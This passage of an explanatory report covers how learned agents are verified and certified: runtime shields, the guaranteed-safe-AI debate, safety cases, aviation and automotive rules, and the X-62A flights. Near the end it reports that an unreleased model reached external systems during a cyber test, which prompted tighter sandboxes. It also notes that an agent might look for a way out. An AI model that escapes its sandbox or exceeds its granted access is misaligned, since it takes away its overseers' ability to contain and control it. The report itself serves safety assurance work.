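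Engineers can instead verify smaller components around the model. A program between the model and its tools can check each request against a rule, such as "after reading a confidential file, send nothing outside the company". This is a shield with one bit of memory, which records whether the agent has read such a file. Like the shield in the one-dimensional example, it works for any model, however large. But it works only if every request passes through it and someone has labelled the confidential files correctly. If the agent may run arbitrary programs, a permitted request could start one that breaks the rule, unless the same restrictions apply to that program.

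Engineers can also verify what the agent produces. If a model writes a sorting program, a proof can show that the program is correct without any analysis of the model. The specification still has to be right. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in order", so the specification must also require that the output contains the same items as the input.

Murray's work on rounding is a real example. Murray developed the mathematical proofs with the AI tools Claude Code and ChatGPT, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The human work was guiding the tools and auditing the definitions, axioms and statements of the main theorems, since a proof assistant can't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. A separate Python program, also written with AI, issues the certificates, and nobody has formally verified it.

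### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove things about what powerful AI systems do in the physical world, as well as about the code those systems write. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI. It requires a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. The braking study has all three parts on a small scale.

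In an essay the same year, Andrew Dickson objected that a proof applies to symbols and not to the physical world. He argued that the most worrying threats, such as engineered diseases, involve systems too complex to model well enough, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions precisely enough for a proof. He also doubted that AI would remove these obstacles soon.

The proposal's defenders accept that a guarantee is only as good as its world model, as with the calculations behind a bridge. They reply that the model need not be exact, because it can allow a range of possible behaviours, like the range of drifts above, as long as the real behaviour is among them. It also need not describe the whole world, because the system can work in one restricted field, with monitoring and a backup controller in case observations stop matching the model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention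 Agency took up this approach in 2024 with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at its launch.

Both sides therefore agree that the proof depends on the model, but they disagree about whether anyone can put a reliable limit on the model's errors. For an electricity grid this is plausible, because engineers know the physics and can measure the equipment. For an agent that negotiates with people, nobody has a list of the relevant variables, let alone limits on them. Allowing for everything people might do would make the set of models so wide that almost no useful specification would hold in all of them. The same thing happens in the one-dimensional example, where no starting state, not even the goal, has a guarantee once a disturbance can be as large as the agent's strongest push of 0.5.

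## What regulators ask for before a learned agent is deployed

Before an authority certifies, or approves, an aircraft or car, the manufacturer has to persuade an assessor that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The authority doesn't normally require a proof, and the assessor can accept test results, calculations, inspections and records of how the team worked.

In many industries the manufacturer sets out this argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers start with one main claim and split it into smaller claims until a test or an analysis can support each one. They also state the assumptions behind the argument.

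For the one-dimensional example, the main claim might be that the agent never crashes when it starts within 2 of the goal. The Lyapunov function V = s² proves this for the equations. The assessor would also want measurements of the drift, a test record for the motor, and evidence that the program on the machine is the one the proof covers. If the drift were 30% instead of 20%, the proof would still be correct, but the safety case would fail.

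The word "acceptably" also allows claims weaker than a proof, since an assessor may accept failures that are rare enough given the harm they cause.

### A safety case for one learned vehicle

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, work through the argument for a simulated delivery vehicle. It has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones. Their method, AMLAS-RL, adapts an earlier one for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known correct answers. Each of its six stages contributes a piece of the safety case:

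1. Decide what the learned policy controls and which safety requirements apply to it. A hazard study for the vehicle found that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones could damage the goods.
2. Put the requirements into a form that the engineers who train the policy can use.
3. Plan the training and the tests. There is no fixed data set to inspect, so the team has to justify the simulator instead. A separate verification team writes a test plan that the developers don't see.
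4. Train the policy, and record the reward function and the other design choices.
5. Let the verification team test and analyse the finished policy.
6. Put the policy into the complete system, try it on realistic missions and log its errors.

The policy turns 48 range readings into speeds for the two wheels. Its reward is its progress towards the goal, minus 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The table gives the results.

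| Requirement | Developers' tests | Independent tests | Starts near the obstacle | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average | 17.52 on average |
| Collide in at most 10% of missions | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

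The first three columns of results come from 1,000, 500 and 250 runs. For the last column, the verification team estimated a Markov chain from another 5,000 runs and analysed it with the program PRISM. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets its requirements in general but fails the first two when it starts 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. They advise returning to the planning stage, so the vehicle never reaches deployment. The separate team found a problem that the developers' random tests had missed.

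An assessor could be stricter about the passes. With 602 successes in 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 57% to 63%, so the tests don't establish a rate of 60%. The Markov chain doesn't establish it either, because its probabilities are also estimated from runs and its states leave out the distance to the goal. The second requirement limits the length of every mission, and an average of 15.5 steps doesn't rule out many missions longer than 20 steps.

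The published formulas also swap the codes for "reached the goal" and "collided", so as written they require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of its missions. The results suggest that the team checked the intended properties, but independent assessors are meant to find errors like this.

### Why a trained network breaks the usual chain

Flight software has long been held to stricter standards. Under DO-178C, the international standard for airborne software, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until they can trace each to specific lines of code and the tests that check them. How rigorous this process must be depends on the function's design assurance level, which ranges from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

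Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain from the industry's side why trained networks don't fit the certification process. Nobody can interpret individual weights, so engineers can't trace a requirement to them. In the one-dimensional example, a person took the 0.5 in the policy directly from the motor's limit, but nobody can trace any of the thousands of weights in the Delft racing drone's network to a source like that.

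Code coverage, the usual measure of thorough testing, is also of little use for a neural network. Testers of important functions must show that their tests ran every line of code and, at the higher levels, took every branch. Almost any input runs through the whole network, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. In the one-dimensional example, a test at s = 0 switches one of the two rectified linear units on and the other off. If the program uses the same short function to compute both units, this test runs every line and both branches. The push is correctly 0, so the test passes without revealing the crash from s = 3.

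The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to fill the gap with what it calls learning assurance. Developers have to show that they found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the network performs well on new inputs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also starts from the premise that standards such as DO-178 are insufficient when data rather than requirements drive development.

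### Where the aviation rules stand

None of the main documents yet gives a developer a settled route to approval for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | final, not binding | acknowledged but not fully addressed |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | draft, comments closed in August | included |
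| EASA rule proposal NPA 2025-07 | comments closed in March, responses still to come | to follow later |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard ARP6983 / ED-324 | draft, due in December | left to a second issue |
| FAA roadmap | published in 2024, no detailed rules | case by case |

Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work with them under supervision. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and none at level A or B. EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 in June. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the person in charge may be remote or absent.

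*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog's summary of the opening chapters of EASA's guidance, explains that EASA doesn't expect anyone to check every behaviour of a learned system, and aims instead to bound and manage the uncertainty. The developer describes precisely the conditions that the system can handle, and this description substitutes for the link between requirements and code that a learned system lacks. For an agent in a closed loop, the description would have to cover all the states it starts from and all those it later reaches, which together make up its reachable set.

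The rule proposal brings the requirements of the EU's AI Act into aviation. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will extend it to reinforcement learning. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that a second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

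Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing an engineering standard that both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) might recognise. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limit the first issue to supervised learning, networks that don't change in operation, and level C or below. The committee planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists December. The page also lists a study of what reinforcement learning would require, due in June 2027.

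This limit depends on how the developer trained the network, not on what it does. The ACAS Xu networks imitate a table of advice, so they count as supervised learning. If reinforcement learning had produced the same weights, the standard would exclude them. (Collision avoidance may be too critical for the standard's first issue in any case.) The distinction still makes sense because supervised learning provides a correct output for every example, so an assessor can measure the error, whereas reinforcement learning provides only a reward.

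The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the finished network. It wants evidence about the network, including how closely its outputs match the expected ones, how large its error will be in use, and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. Measuring the first two requires reference answers, which a policy trained by reinforcement learning usually lacks. A slower planner or a human expert could supply some, but a policy that performs better than its reference would then score badly.

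The FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The first approvals will cover only learned AI. A frozen policy counts as learned even if reinforcement learning produced it. The FAA, the joint standard and EASA's Issue 02 agree on this point, with good reason, since a proof about one policy doesn't carry over to its next update.

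Formal methods have a small role here. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them as one of several techniques that EASA is exploring as acceptable evidence for neural networks. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, sets a precedent by letting developers of ordinary software replace some tests with formal analysis.

### From an altitude adviser to a fighter aircraft

The most advanced civil case that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe is much simpler than a racing drone. Collins Aerospace built a compact network that recommends a cruising altitude, to replace an algorithm that needs more computation. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins sent the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. They then agreed on how to show compliance, and the FAA recorded the method in an approved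 paper. Although the network is only one component of the software, it had to meet the usual assurance requirements in full.

Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account. The agreement covers how to show compliance, which comes before approval of a particular product. A network that gives occasional advice also avoids most of the closed-loop problem, because its output reaches the aircraft only through the pilot.

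Military test pilots have given learned agents far more control. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California, with extra computers that let experimental software fly it. Several teams in a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, used reinforcement learning in simulators to train agents for close-range air combat. The agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. In September 2023 they flew it against a human pilot in an ordinary F-16, with the two aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA counted 21 test flights in that period and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

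Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off, but DARPA says they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft also has monitors that disconnect experimental software when it exceeds set limits. The Air Force approved the flights through its own test process, so the approval covered a crewed experiment, not routine use.

DARPA's public account of the flights contains no proof that the agents keep their distance from every starting position. Even 21 flawless flights with unchanged software would be compatible with a failure rate of 13%, and the software kept changing. The safety argument therefore depends on the crew and the monitors, which act as a backup controller. If the closing speed was 1,200 miles per hour, aircraft 2,000 feet apart on a collision course would meet in 1.1 seconds, so the pilot would have to take over well before then.

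### Cars, machines and the AI Act

Road-vehicle standards separate two sources of danger. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough for the situation. The crash from 3 in the one-dimensional example falls under ISO 21448, since neither the motor nor the network is faulty. The standard requires the manufacturer to look for dangerous scenarios nobody has thought of yet, and to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification from December 2024, adds requirements for AI in vehicles, including evidence about data and training, and a safety argument for the AI system.

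Since 2021, UN Regulation No. 157 has allowed authorities to approve systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. The authorities audit the manufacturer's safety documents and test the car on a track and on the road. The system must avoid any collision that a competent and careful driver could avoid, and the regulation includes a numerical model of such a driver for cases where another car cuts in. With that model, the requirement is close to a formal specification, and a reachability tool could in principle check a small policy against it. A broader UN regulation on automated driving was on the agenda for June 2026. Its draft combines a safety case with audits, physical tests and reports from vehicles in use.

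For factory machines, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour evolves by itself. The regulation applies from January 2027.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for listed uses, such as safety components of critical infrastructure, and in August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Providers need risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act sets no numerical failure rate and doesn't require a proof. It allows systems to keep learning after sale, but the provider must control feedback loops in which the system's outputs become its later inputs. Cars and aircraft are mostly exempt from these direct duties. Their regulators have to write the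 requirements into sector rules instead, so EASA proposed its specifications in response to the Act.

### Safety cases for training runs

Developers of large language models have begun to adopt the same idea. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions in August 2026 after an unreleased model reached external systems during a cyber test. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and restarted it at the end of the month. In September it called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue.

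Such a case has to cover an agent that is still learning, which the aviation documents mostly leave for later, and one whose closed loop nobody can yet describe precisely enough for a proof. Claims about sandboxes and permissions are easier to support because these controls, like shields, don't depend on the agent's weights. By analysing the sandbox, the developer could support a claim such as "no program in this sandbox can open an outside connection", but not "the agent will not look for a way out".

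Feakins and colleagues describe the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as nascent. A controller's safety case can draw on a list of hazards, a description of the operating conditions and years of experience with similar machines. Little of this exists for a new frontier model, so its developer has to argue what the hazards are before arguing that the evidence covers them.

### Which evidence meets which requirement

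The methods described in the earlier sections would enter a safety case at different points.

| Evidence | Requirement it could support | What the assessor would still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Maps of how trajectories separate and where they end | testing of difficult and borderline cases | what happens between the sampled starts |
| Proofs about single decisions | stable outputs when inputs change slightly | what a series of such decisions leads to |
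| Reachable sets | no unsafe state from a stated region within a stated time | whether the region and the model match real use |
| Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates | reaching the goal, or staying safe without a time limit | the same, and who checked the certificate |
| Shields | a fixed safety limit that holds for any policy | whether the sensors and the backup controller are reliable |
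| Test runs | performance and failure rates in ordinary use | how often very rare failures occur |

Shields fit existing rules best, because a shield can be ordinary software whose requirements engineers can trace to code. ASTM F3269, a standard for aircraft with functions too complex to verify fully, already describes this kind of arrangement. Even with a shield, the network still needs scrutiny. EASA does not lower an assurance level merely because a network is part of a larger system, so the developer would have to show that the shield still works when the network fails.

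The software used to produce a proof may also need approval. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) explains that an AI-based tool needs qualification if a safety activity relies on its output unchecked, but not if someone fully and independently checks that output. The same reasoning applies to network verifiers, which can contain errors, as Yang and colleagues found. Certificates have an advantage because a second program can check a Lyapunov function without repeating the search for it.

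Regulators also have several requirements that none of these methods address. EASA wants users to receive explanations they can understand in time to act on them. A map of basins may help an engineer, but it won't show a pilot why the aircraft is turning left. EASA also asks whether the human role is realistic, and warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. Showing that a tired pilot notices a fault and takes over in time requires experiments with pilots. Organisations also have to detect misuse, cyberattacks and changes in the data after deployment, and decide who is responsible when an automated system makes the decision.

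No method can show that the list of requirements is complete. Imrie and colleagues point out that their delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse. It could then damage the goods while meeting all three of its requirements, because none of them specifies which way it should face.
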